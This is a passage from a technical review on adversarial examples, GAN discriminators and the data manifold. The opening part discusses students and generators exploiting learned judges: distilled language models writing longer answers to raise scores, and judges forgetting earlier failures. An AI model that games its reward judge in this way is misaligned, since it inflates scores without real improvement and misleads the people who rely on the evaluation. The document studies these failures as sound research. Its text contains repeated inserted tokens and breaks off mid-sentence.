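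On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the new classifier may have learned to recognise the pattern network's style rather than meaningless images. When Nguyen and colleagues gave it 70 recognisable PicBreeder images, it put 45 of them in the class for pattern-network images. Retraining therefore defends against this search, but may do little against one that makes images in another way.

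In these tests, the classifier was frozen again during each new search. A judge that trains alongside a generator changes before the generator can fully exploit an error, so retraining can work without making the judge reliable. For example, when Farnia and Ozdaglar froze discriminators that had trained alongside their generators, training the generators further made the images worse. On this evidence, a judge from the end of a successful training run is not safe to reuse as a fixed reward.

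The recent experiments also show signs of exploits that retraining reduced but did not remove. The students that Chi and colleagues trained with the retrained judge wrote answers averaging 371 to 439 tokens on the main test set, up to a third longer than the teacher's. Every student wrote longer answers than it had before training. Chi and colleagues also rejected checkpoints whose answers were outside an acceptable range of lengths, so the published averages may understate the increase. Still, people preferred these students' answers to the untrained models' in most comparisons, which suggests that much of the improvement was real.

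For images, Mao and colleagues acknowledge that some of PickScore's bias remained. Their retrained version beat the original Stable Diffusion 3 on aesthetics in 72.6% of comparisons but tended to lose on image quality. Generated pictures also scored higher than the references throughout training, which is a warning sign by their own account. They got better results by replacing PickScore with DINO, a general-purpose vision network, and retraining only a small classifier on top of it. This version beat the original model on aesthetics, quality and match to the prompt, even though most of the judge was frozen.

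A retrained judge can also fail when there is no exploit. In *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that the loss used by Chi and colleagues compares the student's answers only with the teacher's. For a given average student score, the loss is lowest when all eight student answers to a prompt score the same. But the student learns from the differences between those scores, divided by their standard deviation, so scores of 1.00 and 1.01 can change the student as much as scores of 1 and 3. When the gap is tiny, that change may be mostly noise. In a run of 1,500 steps, about 8.5% of the groups of answers had a score spread below 15% of the overall spread, and this proportion hardly changed during the run.

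Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence that exploits can change in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*. They argue that a judge trained only on the student's latest answers can forget earlier failures, which the student may then repeat. Suppose a mistake falls from 20% of the answers to 0.1%. It then appears about once in every four batches of 256 new answers, so training does little to keep the judge scoring it low. If half of each batch comes from older answers, 20% of which contain the mistake, it appears about 26 times per batch.

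Ma and colleagues made this change and kept the judge's batch size the same. In one run of 748 updates, the number of times the judge did worse than chance on new answers, preferring the student's to the teacher's more often than not, fell from six to one. Their students scored 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points higher on average than those trained with the usual retraining, depending on which of three language models did the scoring. The gains are small but appear in all 24 comparisons, although these share prompts and are not independent. The store of old answers goes back only 16 updates, so the judge could still forget a mistake that doesn't recur within that span.

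## Do adversarial examples and generated images lie off the data manifold?

A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but most points in that space look like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a set with far fewer dimensions, called the data manifold. Turning the camera slightly or dimming the light moves a photograph along the manifold, because the result is still a plausible photograph, while brightening every second pixel moves it off. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates that the images in a CIFAR-10 class vary in only about 10 to 20 dimensions, depending on the measure.

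An adversarial example is on-manifold if it could have occurred as real data, and off-manifold otherwise. A network trained only on real images gets no direct information about the space off the manifold. If adversarial examples and generated images both lie there, they may exploit the same weakness.

### Data on a line in a plane

Suppose all data lie on the horizontal axis of a plane, with positives at $(1, 0)$ and negatives at $(-1, 0)$. A classifier with the score $x_1 + 10x_2$ labels every point correctly, and so would one with any other number in place of 10, because $x_2$ is zero throughout the data. Without regularisation, gradient descent leaves the weight on $x_2$ at its initial value, because the gradient for that weight is proportional to $x_2$.

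An attack that stays on the line has to move a positive point by 1 to reach the boundary. An attack that can leave the line has to move it by only $1/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.1, at an angle of 84° to the line. An image has thousands of directions off the manifold, so small weights in each can produce a slope as steep as the 10 used here. With 3,000 directions, a weight of 0.18 in each is enough.

### Two thin sets and a perfect discriminator

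A generator's images also form a thin set. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (Arjovsky and Bottou, 2017) proves that the set of outputs from a generator built from the usual layers has at most as many dimensions as the noise vector has entries. The noise vector usually has far fewer entries than an image has pixel values, so the outputs have zero volume in image space. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) calls this set the generator manifold, to distinguish it from the data manifold.

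Two thin sets are unlikely to coincide. For example, two curves in a plane may cross at a few points, but if they overlap along a whole stretch, a tiny random shift is enough to separate them. Arjovsky and Bottou prove more generally that unless the manifolds of real and generated data line up exactly, their overlap is negligible, and some discriminator gives almost all real data a score of 1 and almost all generated data a score of 0.

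The proof is simplest when the sets don't touch. Let $\delta$ be the smallest distance between them. A smooth discriminator $D$ can equal 1 within $\delta/3$ of the data and 0 within $\delta/3$ of the generated images. This discriminator makes no errors, but its gradient is zero around every generated image, so the generator has no direction in which to move. Any smooth perfect discriminator has the same problem, because a score can't go below 0, so an image that scores 0 is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero.

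The Jensen–Shannon divergence, which the generator minimises in the ideal 2014 game, also stops being informative when the sets are separate, because it then equals its maximum of $\log 2$ however close they are. In the Dirac-GAN, where the data are at 0 and the generator outputs $\theta$, the divergence is $\log 2$ at both $\theta = 1$ and $\theta = 0.001$.

To test the theory, Arjovsky and Bottou trained a DCGAN for 1, 10 and 25 epochs (passes through the data), then froze the generator and trained a discriminator from scratch. The discriminator's error quickly went to zero, even against the generator trained for 25 epochs, whose images looked remarkably good. Its accuracy sometimes reached 100% in fewer than 50 updates, which leaves little time to memorise the training images, as BigGAN's discriminators had done. Under the original loss, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of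 magnitude over 4,000 discriminator updates in what Arjovsky and Bottou call the best case.

The usual replacement loss, which trains the generator to raise $\log D$, has a different problem. When $D$ is close to zero, the loss's gradient is almost exactly the slope of the discriminator's logit. Correct classification requires the logit to be very low at the generated images but barely constrains which way it slopes there. Arjovsky and Bottou prove that the generator's updates have infinite variance if the discriminator's remaining errors are independent random noise, an assumption they admit is too strong. But in their experiments, the gradient grew and became noisier as the discriminator improved, except when the DCGAN had already converged, and the updates made the images noticeably worse.

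Between the two sets, the 2014 theory leaves the discriminator's score unspecified. Suppose the data are at 0 and the generated images at 1. One good discriminator might have a score that falls steadily from 0 to 1. Another might have a score that drops just to the right of 0, stays low until 1 and then rises again. Both classify the data almost perfectly, but the second could lead the generator away from the data. GANs presumably work because real discriminators stop well short of perfection and tend to vary smoothly across the gap. (Adding noise to images or penalising large gradients makes this more likely.)

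Arjovsky and Bottou also connect their argument to adversarial examples. Suppose the discriminator trains on images with added noise, but the generator receives its gradient at images without noise. The set of noise-free generated images has zero volume, so the discriminator can misjudge all of them without increasing its own loss, even though the generator's loss depends on exactly those images. Arjovsky and Bottou warn that such a discriminator would be "extremely susceptible to adversarial examples" and that the generator could reach a low loss with meaningless images. This is a geometric version of the 2014 worry about blind spots, but they don't test it experimentally.

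### Boundaries that run close to the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, proposed an explanation much like the example of the line in the plane. A class boundary that cuts across the data manifold can be tilted so that it also runs close to the manifold, and a short step off the manifold then crosses the boundary. They offered this as an alternative to Goodfellow's linear explanation, partly because they could construct classes of images on which linear models have no adversarial examples.

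In their account, the tilt depends on regularisation. With very strong regularisation, the boundary approaches that of a classifier that assigns each image to the class whose average is nearest, and adversarial examples are weakest. With very weak regularisation, the classifier overfits by tilting the boundary, and small perturbations can fool it. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes the tilt in directions in which the data hardly vary.

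*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel, 2021) extends the picture to curved boundaries. In this model, training first moves the boundary close to the whole data manifold, then forms shallow dimples in it that put each training image on the correct side. Images of a cat and a bowl of guacamole may be far apart along the manifold, but the boundary passes just above or below each one. If the classifier's output changes steeply off the manifold, the dimples can be shallow, which makes training easier but also makes attacks easier.

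Shamir and colleagues observed both phases in a small network trained on points along a line in a plane. On CIFAR-10, they could measure only the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. That distance fell in the first few epochs and then fluctuated, which fits their account, although it was already small before training.

They also measured the direction of successful attacks on image classifiers. To approximate the manifold, they trained autoencoders, networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct it. Small changes to the code gave them the directions along the manifold near each image. They divided the length of each attack's perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. A higher ratio means the perturbation is closer to perpendicular to the manifold.

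| Dataset | Dimensions of image / code | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for attacks | Distance for an on-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 / 16 | 7.0 | 3.68 | 3.6 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 / 128 | 4.9 | 5.59 | 6.2 times |
| ImageNet | 150,528 / 3,584 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 5.7 times |

The attacks made average angles of roughly 74° to 80° with the manifold. Random noise would make angles of about 78° to 82°, because most directions lead off a thin set. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which the attacks made a larger angle than random noise would. The last column mostly repeats the one before it, so it isn't independent evidence. If the classifier's score is nearly linear close to the image, an attack that has to stay on the manifold can use only the part of the gradient that lies along the manifold, so it must be longer by about the same ratio.

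These measurements show that attacks mostly leave the approximate manifold, and that leaving it makes them several times shorter. They are weaker evidence for Shamir and colleagues' claim that training produces especially steep slopes off the manifold, because a classifier whose off-manifold slopes were largely left over from initialisation could give similar ratios.

### More evidence that attacks leave the manifold

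In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset, FONTS, so that they would not have to approximate the manifold. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated by known amounts. After a PGD attack on a letter, they searched for the closest image that the same font and letter could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same on EMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, where they roughly approximated the manifold using each image's 50 nearest neighbours.

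The caveat about random noise also applies here. The transformations have six parameters and the images have 784 pixels, so random noise would make an angle of about 85° with the manifold.

In *PixelDefend*, Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) used generative models to estimate how probable an image is under the distribution of the training data. Attacked images mostly had low probability, whatever the attack or the classifier, which is another sign that they differ from real images. Statistical tests could detect changes that people can't see. Song and colleagues also changed images to make them more probable before classifying them, and claimed 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) reduced that to 9% with a better attack, which suggests that classifiers can also fail on images that are more probable under a generative model.

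Similarly, *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks on CLIP, a network that matches images with text, shift the network's internal representation of an image in directions along which the representations of ordinary images rarely vary. The manifold here is in CLIP's feature space, however, so the result is little evidence of where the attacked images lie in pixel space.

### Errors on the manifold

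Attacks may usually leave the manifold because that is the shortest route to an error, not because the classifier makes no errors on it. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*), using data whose manifold is known exactly. The two classes were concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3.

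They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran PGD from points on the inner sphere, moving each point back onto the sphere after every step, and found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting point. For comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart. The errors were therefore extremely rare but close to almost every point.

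The explanation is that a small part of a high-dimensional sphere can be close to nearly all of it. If a classifier gets a fraction $\mu$ of an $n$-dimensional sphere of radius 1 wrong, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With an error rate of 1%, this is about 0.10 in 500 dimensions and 0.01 in 50,000. With an error rate of one in ten million, it is still only 0.23 in 500 dimensions. The bound applies to every classifier, whatever its architecture or training.

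The bound doesn't make adversarial examples inevitable. Gilmer and colleagues trained another kind of network, whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, until it separated the spheres perfectly. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a near-perfect robust classifier for the same data, based on the distances between points. Both classifiers are consistent with the bound because their error rates are at or near zero.

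Spheres are also a poor model of images. A sphere in 500-dimensional space has 499 dimensions, so an attack can move in 499 independent directions along the manifold and only one off it. For images, the proportions are roughly reversed. Gilmer and colleagues found that the sphere argument does not carry over directly to MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits at an average distance of 6.59, while the errors of an ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate were only 1.3 away on average, so the geometry of the digits doesn't force errors to be as close as they are. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly treats the sphere bound as a warning about geometry, not as proof that robust image classification is impossible.

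Stutz and colleagues looked for on-manifold errors in images by changing the numbers that a decoder turns into an image, so that the decoder could produce every altered image. For FONTS, the decoder was the known transformation. For the other datasets, they trained a VAE-GAN (a combination of an autoencoder and a GAN) for each class. The attack worked on all the datasets, though on-manifold examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8.

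Stutz and colleagues then trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. More training data reduced both the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks, but hardly affected the success rate of ordinary attacks. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors found by an attack. If so, on-manifold and off-manifold examples need different remedies, because more real data help with errors on the manifold but provide little information about what the classifier should do off it.

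This result is strong evidence against the claim that all adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, but most ordinary attacks may still produce examples that do. It also clarifies the near twins that Li and colleagues found among generated images, where the discriminator accepts one image and rejects another that looks almost the same. Both images lie on the generator's manifold, so these are on-manifold errors relative to the generator, whether or not the images also lie on the data manifold.

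### How much of image space does each class occupy?

Salvatore and colleagues argue that lying off the data manifold can't fully explain adversarial examples, because some adversarial examples lie on it. They propose instead that each class takes up so much of image space that every image is close to every class. They sample the region that a network assigns to a class by starting from random noise and following the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 0.9.

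For an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, the samples looked like noise and varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images by the same measure. Across 18 networks, those whose samples varied in fewer dimensions resisted attacks better, but even the most robust network's samples varied in about 250. For CLIP, the region for a string of gibberish had about as many dimensions as the region for "a photo of a bedroom". In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) similarly found that images changed drastically without changing the classifier's answer were spread widely through the input space.

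The gap between 3,060 and 10 dimensions probably overstates the difference between networks and people. Salvatore and colleagues compare everything the network accepts as a cat with photographs of cats, not with everything a person would accept. People still recognise a cat when every pixel changes slightly at random, so the set of images they accept also extends in every direction. The samples also start as random noise, which varies in nearly all dimensions, and they keep most of that variation if a short step is enough to reach the class. A high dimension may therefore partly reflect a short distance to the class, instead of explaining it.

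### Leaving the data and approaching it

An attack moves a real image a short distance to a point the classifier has never trained on, whereas a generator starts far from the data and has to follow the discriminator's gradient towards it. The generator's outputs may never reach the data manifold exactly. In the DCGAN test, a new discriminator could still separate good-looking generated images from real ones. If an image must lie exactly on the manifold to count as on it, both attacked and generated images are usually off it.

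An ordinary classifier has no training data in that region, whereas a discriminator gets some in every round from the generator's current images. Adversarial training does something similar for a classifier, but only within the perturbation budget around real images.

*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) adds a possible reason why generators benefit little from off-manifold errors. It argues that attacks that drift off the manifold exploit the peculiarities of one network and so often fail on others. It keeps attacks closer to the manifold with simple operations such as resizing the image. In GAN training, the discriminator changes slightly in every round, so an error that doesn't transfer would soon stop helping the generator. But successive versions of one discriminator are much more alike than separately trained networks, so the effect may be weaker there.

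### A manifold that nobody has observed

All of these comparisons depend on the position of the data manifold, which researchers can only approximate for natural images. The error in the approximation can be larger than the distance they want to measure. On CIFAR-10, Shamir and colleagues report an average distance of 7.88 between an image and its reconstruction, while their attacks moved images by only about 0.3. Their mean squared error of 0.0001 seems to imply a much smaller distance, about 0.55, but even that is larger than the distance the attacks moved the images. Their measurements therefore depend on the approximate manifold having the right direction near each image, even though its position is wrong.

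The number of dimensions is also uncertain. Shamir and colleagues used 128 for two CIFAR-10 classes but say this may be too many. With 20 dimensions, the ratio for random noise would rise from 4.9 to about 12.4, and the ratio for the attacks would change by an unknown amount. Real photographs also contain sensor noise, which spreads them slightly in every direction. Arjovsky and Bottou's assumption that data have zero volume is therefore an idealisation, although a very thin layer of data could cause much the same problems in practice.

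The most serious difficulty is that the two fields often treat a generator's output in opposite ways. Stutz and colleagues use a VAE-GAN's range as the data manifold, so every image it produces is on the manifold by definition. Arjovsky and Bottou treat the generator's range as a separate set that almost never coincides with the data. The same generated image could therefore count as on-manifold in a study of attacks and off-manifold in a study of GANs. Stutz and colleagues recognise the problem and point to an irregular letter A from one of their learned decoders that lies outside the true manifold.

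FONTS would allow a fairer comparison because its manifold is known. One could train a GAN on the letters, measure how far its images lie from the manifold, and do the same for attacked letters. If the generated letters moved closer to the manifold during training as their discriminator scores rose, the discriminator's gradient would be moving them towards the data. If their scores rose but the distance didn't fall, they would be much more like adversarial examples.

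## Why are adversarial changes hard to see when generated images are not?

People rarely notice an adversarial change because the attacker keeps it small. A generator has no such budget.

The budget doesn't explain why a change too small to notice is enough to fool a network, or why larger changes can be just as meaningless to people. Nguyen and colleagues evolved fooling images without a budget, but people could not have guessed most of the classes that AlexNet assigned to them. Networks must therefore also rely on patterns that people don't use. These patterns could be accidents of one network's training or real information about the data.

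### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of these patterns are real information. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robust if it still does so after the worst change within the budget:

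$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0 .$$

Suppose two features both equal 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs. An attack can shift the first by only 0.1, so it is robust. The second depends on a faint pattern, and an attack can shift it by 3. Its value for a cat can then fall to $-2$, so it is useful but non-robust. Both features separate unaltered images of cats and dogs equally well, so nothing in ordinary training favors the robust one.

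To test whether real images contain useful non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues trained a classifier on images that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next class in the list, so every cat gets the target "deer".
3. Use 100 steps of PGD to make the classifier assign the image to its target class. The Euclidean budget is 0.5, which is about 2.3 brightness levels out of 255 if spread evenly over all the values.
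4. Replace the image's label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered images and their new labels.
6. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

In the second version, every image in the new training set looks mislabelled to a person; a cat, for example, is labelled "deer". A classifier that learned only from what people can see would call every clean cat a deer and score close to zero. The new classifier got 43.7% of the clean test images right, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. With random targets, the accuracy was 63.3%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the accuracies were 64.4% with fixed targets, 87.9% with random targets and 96.6% with ordinary training.

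The faint pattern that the attack adds to a picture of a cat must therefore have something in common with real photographs of deer. Otherwise a classifier that learned the pattern could not recognise deer in new photographs.

Ilyas and colleagues also trained five other kinds of network on the fixed-target images. The kinds that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. This suggests that attacks transfer between networks because the networks learn similar non-robust features.

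### Features and bugs

The online journal *Distill* published comments on the experiment, with replies from the original team. In one comment, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) pointed out that the random-target version might not isolate invisible patterns. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and $-1$ for dogs. Random labels make it useless, since half the images labelled "cat" are dogs. But if the attack shifts it by 0.1 towards the target, its average becomes 0.1 for images labelled "cat" and $-0.1$ for those labelled "dog". A new classifier could learn this visible feature from that small difference and use it to do well on clean images.

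Goh measured this leakage with a linear model limited to ten robust features. Trained on the random-target images, it classified 23.5% of clean test images correctly, so visible features could explain some of the 63.3%. Trained on the fixed-target images, it classified only 6.81% correctly, worse than guessing, because the robust features in that version point to the wrong class and the attack is too weak to reverse them. The team's reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), gives this as a main reason for including the fixed-target version. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was stronger evidence.

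Nakkiran (2019) raised a different objection in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by constructing adversarial examples that carry no useful features. The method changes an image so that one network gives the target class while ten others, trained separately on the same data, still give the correct class. With a max-norm budget of 8/255, these examples fooled the intended network 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8%. Ordinary PGD examples transferred 52.1% of the time.

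Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of example. The table shows how often the new classifier labeled clean images correctly, and how often it gave them the label of the next class, as a classifier that relied on visible content would.

| Source of the altered training images | Budget | Correct label | Next class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, ordinary classifier | Euclidean, 0.5 | 43.7% | 16.2% |
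| Ilyas and colleagues, robust classifier | Euclidean, 0.5 | 5.8% | 65.5% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | Euclidean, 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, ordinary PGD | Max norm, 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, non-transferring examples | Max norm, 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |

The new classifier learned almost nothing that holds for clean images when it was trained on the non-transferring examples. These examples reflect bugs in one network, although their changes are just as hard to see as those in the examples that do transfer.

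Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples, not all, come from useful features, so fixing a network's bugs will not make it robust. They also took Nakkiran's result as further evidence that examples transfer because of shared features, since networks also learned nothing from the examples that didn't transfer.

They added that their classifiers learned the invisible patterns better than the visible ones. That is true of their fixed-target run, but in Nakkiran's max-norm run with ordinary PGD, the new classifier followed the visible content more often. Which patterns a classifier learns better seems to depend on the attack and the network.

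Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, questioned whether patterns that help only a classifier should be called features. They made sets of images containing mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, as judged by a classifier, and trained three other kinds of model on them: one that learned to match different views of the same image, one that learned to fill in hidden patches, and a diffusion model. What these models learned from the robust images was nearly as useful for classification as what they learned from ordinary photographs, but what they learned from the non-robust images was hardly usable. They concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts for one type of training.

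This narrows the claim by Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't refute it. A pattern that helps classify new photographs is correlated with their labels, even if it doesn't help a model trained for another purpose.

### What a discriminator could learn from invisible patterns

None of these experiments involved a GAN, but a discriminator could also learn regularities that people can't see. Suppose the processing inside cameras leaves a faint texture in every real photograph. A discriminator can use the texture to reject generated images that lack it, and its gradient then pushes the generator to add the texture. This raises the generated images' scores without changing how they look to a person.

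A generator that reproduces the texture is learning the data rather than cheating, even though this looks like the failure Goodfellow and colleagues worried about in 2014. GAN training aims to match the real distribution, which includes the texture. CycleGAN's hidden signal is different, because real maps don't contain it. Reproducing the texture may still be wasted effort if the only goal is pictures that people like.

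The generator also has to match the strength of the texture in real photographs. If that strength is 1, a discriminator whose score rises steadily with the texture will score a generated image with strength 3 above a real one. Further training should correct this, but a frozen discriminator would keep giving the generated image the higher score.

A rising score without a visible improvement therefore doesn't show that a generator has found a blind spot. One test, suggested by Nakkiran's construction, is to train several discriminators separately on the same real and generated images, then check whether an invisible change that raises one discriminator's score also raises the others'. If it does, the change probably adds something that real images have; otherwise, it probably exploits a bug in that one discriminator. It would be better to use several designs, since discriminators of the same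 design might share some bugs.

### How much people notice

People are somewhat sensitive to the patterns that fool ordinary networks. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed 38 people pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by high-contrast masks that interrupted further visual processing. Each person chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The researchers designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, each behind a layer that imitated the eye's blurring, and changed pixels by up to 32 levels out of 255. As a control, they turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it, which kept its size and texture but almost removed its effect on networks.

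People made more mistakes on the attacked pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, and put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points (95% confidence interval). The average difference was about two-thirds of a standard deviation (Cohen's $d$ = 0.66).

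The perturbation could have caused some of those mistakes by covering up useful details. When Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 people unlimited time on the cat and dog pictures, the participants still made slightly more errors on the attacked ones, 13.5% against 8.9%. But Elsayed and colleagues had also included pictures from neither class. For example, people had to answer "cat" or "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". They chose the targeted class more often than chance in all three pairs of classes. Covering up details of an aeroplane would not by itself make it look more like a dog than a cat.

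Veerabadran and colleagues then removed the time limit and used much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 levels. In one experiment, 389 people saw two nearly identical versions of a picture, each altered towards a different wrong class, and chose which looked more like one of those classes. For example, they might be asked which of two omelettes looked more like a cat. Averaged over all sizes of change, people chose the version altered towards the named class 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected by chance. When changes were limited to 2 levels, they did so on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a network that the attack had not targeted.

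The same patterns bias people and networks in the same direction, but they affect people only very slightly. The effect could be detected reliably mainly because hundreds of people took part. It appears when people can't choose an answer from the visible content, as with two versions of the same omelette picture. When people had to classify a single altered picture, they made few errors even at 16 levels.

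The kind of network also affects how meaningful the changes look to people. In another experiment, people compared changes computed from a convolutional network with changes computed from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of an image directly. They more often chose the self-attention version as closer to the target class ($d = 0.91$), possibly because its changes followed the edges of objects more closely.

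Removing the limit on the size of the change doesn't reliably make an ordinary network's patterns readable. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018), participants guessed which of eight labels a network had given to images resembling television static, and 81% of them did better than chance. But *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* found that agreement between people and networks on such images was weak, varied greatly from person to person and image to image, and fell to near chance under stricter controls. Much of the agreement seemed to come from educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour, helped by the short list of possible answers.

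### The same budget with a robust network

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, come closest to separating the two causes of invisibility. They kept the budget the same and changed only the network that guided the attack. People saw each image for 200 milliseconds, without a mask, and chose one of nine animal classes. The largest Euclidean budget was 30, and random changes of that size leave people's answers stable.

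Attacks made using an ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the attack used a network adversarially trained at a budget of 3, people chose a class other than the original about 90% of the time. When the attack aimed at a particular class, people chose that class 60% of the time, against about 11% by chance. Blending the image with a real picture of the target class, within the same budget, had no such effect. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the result doesn't depend on giving people very little time to look.

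The changes were not tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean budget of 30 allows an average change of about 20 levels out of 255 for every value in the image, more than the largest change in the unhurried experiments of Veerabadran and colleagues. But the ordinary network had the same allowance and still produced changes that people ignored. A small budget can hide a change, but here the network determined whether the change meant anything to people. (Robust classifiers also tend to have input gradients in which people can recognise parts of objects.)

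A standard budget doesn't always hide the change either. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a classifier that kept 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard set of four strong attacks, with a max-norm budget of 8/255. They then had people look at attacked images that had fooled it. From this small study, they estimate that about 10% of all the attacked images no longer fit their original labels, and that people would score about 90% on them. In one case, people no longer agreed that a picture of a horse showed a horse.

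If all of those images are among the 26% that the classifier got wrong, almost two in five of its apparent errors were on pictures whose content had changed. Bartoldson and colleagues argue that attacks should be limited to images that keep their label. As classifiers become more robust, the usual assumption that a small budget guarantees an unchanged label fails more often. An attacker can no longer succeed with meaningless patterns and has to change what the picture shows, which is much closer to what a generator does.

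### Generated images that only a detector rejects

Generated images can also differ from real ones in ways that only a network detects. By 2020, people had trouble recognising the best generated faces, according to *Detecting CNN-Generated Facial Images in Real-World Scenarios* (Hulzebosch, Ibrahimi and Worring, 2020). A network trained to tell real from generated images could still do so in many cases. In *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, Wang, Zhang and Owens (2019) collected images from 11 generators, including StyleGAN, BigGAN and CycleGAN. They trained an ordinary classifier on images from just one generator, ProGAN, with careful processing and augmentation. The classifier could also detect images from generators it had not been trained on, including some that were not GANs.

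Wang and colleagues suggest that these generators share systematic flaws. One likely source is the way convolutional generators repeatedly enlarge a coarse grid into a full image, which can leave a faint regular pattern. If the flaws come from the architecture, the generator may be unable to remove them even when the discriminator detects them. That would fit Arjovsky and Bottou's finding that a newly trained discriminator could quickly separate real images from those of a good DCGAN.

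In these cases, the network's sensitivity to invisible patterns leads it to the right answer. A detector uses a faint pattern to recognise a generated image that a person would accept, since an image can look right to people and still be measurably different from the data. An attack uses the same sensitivity to make a classifier misread a photograph, by adding a faint pattern that can leave the photograph looking unchanged but still provide evidence for another class.

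Detectors were less reliable outside controlled tests. Hulzebosch and colleagues tested them on unfamiliar generators, unfamiliar data and processed images, and concluded that they were not yet robust enough for real-world use. Small changes to an image, whether accidental or deliberate, can also make detectors fail. These results predate the widespread use of diffusion models, so they don't show how well people or detectors can identify generated images in 2026.

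## Does a GAN train better when its discriminator resists attacks?

If the 2014 worry about blind spots is right, a discriminator that resists attacks should improve GAN training. Several groups have tried this, and their GANs usually improved, though often not by much. The results are hard to interpret because making a discriminator resist attacks also makes its score change less when its input changes, which may help training for reasons unrelated to blind spots.

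### From an attack to a gradient penalty

Let $g$ be the input gradient of the discriminator's score (its logit) at some image. A small change $\delta$ alters the score by about $g \cdot \delta$, so the effect of an attack depends on the size of $g$ and on what limits $\delta$. For the two-pixel discriminator with $g = (3, 4)$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the effects are:

| Change to the image | Effect on the score | Example |
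|---|---|---|
| Best change of Euclidean length $\epsilon$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2$ | 0.5 |
| Best change of up to $\epsilon$ per pixel | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_1$, the sum of absolute entries | 0.7 |
| Plain gradient step $\epsilon g$ | $\epsilon \lVert g \rVert_2^2$ | 2.5 |

The best change points along the gradient under the Euclidean budget and is the FGSM step under the per-pixel budget. *Virtual Adversarial Training* (2017) also approximates the worst perturbation separately for these two norms. The plain gradient step has no fixed budget. Its length is $\epsilon$ times the gradient's length, here 0.5, so the step is largest where the discriminator is steepest.

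Now suppose the discriminator trains on attacked real images. Its loss on a real image is $-\log D(x)$, and lowering the score by a small amount raises this loss by about $1 - D(x)$ times that amount. For the Euclidean attack,

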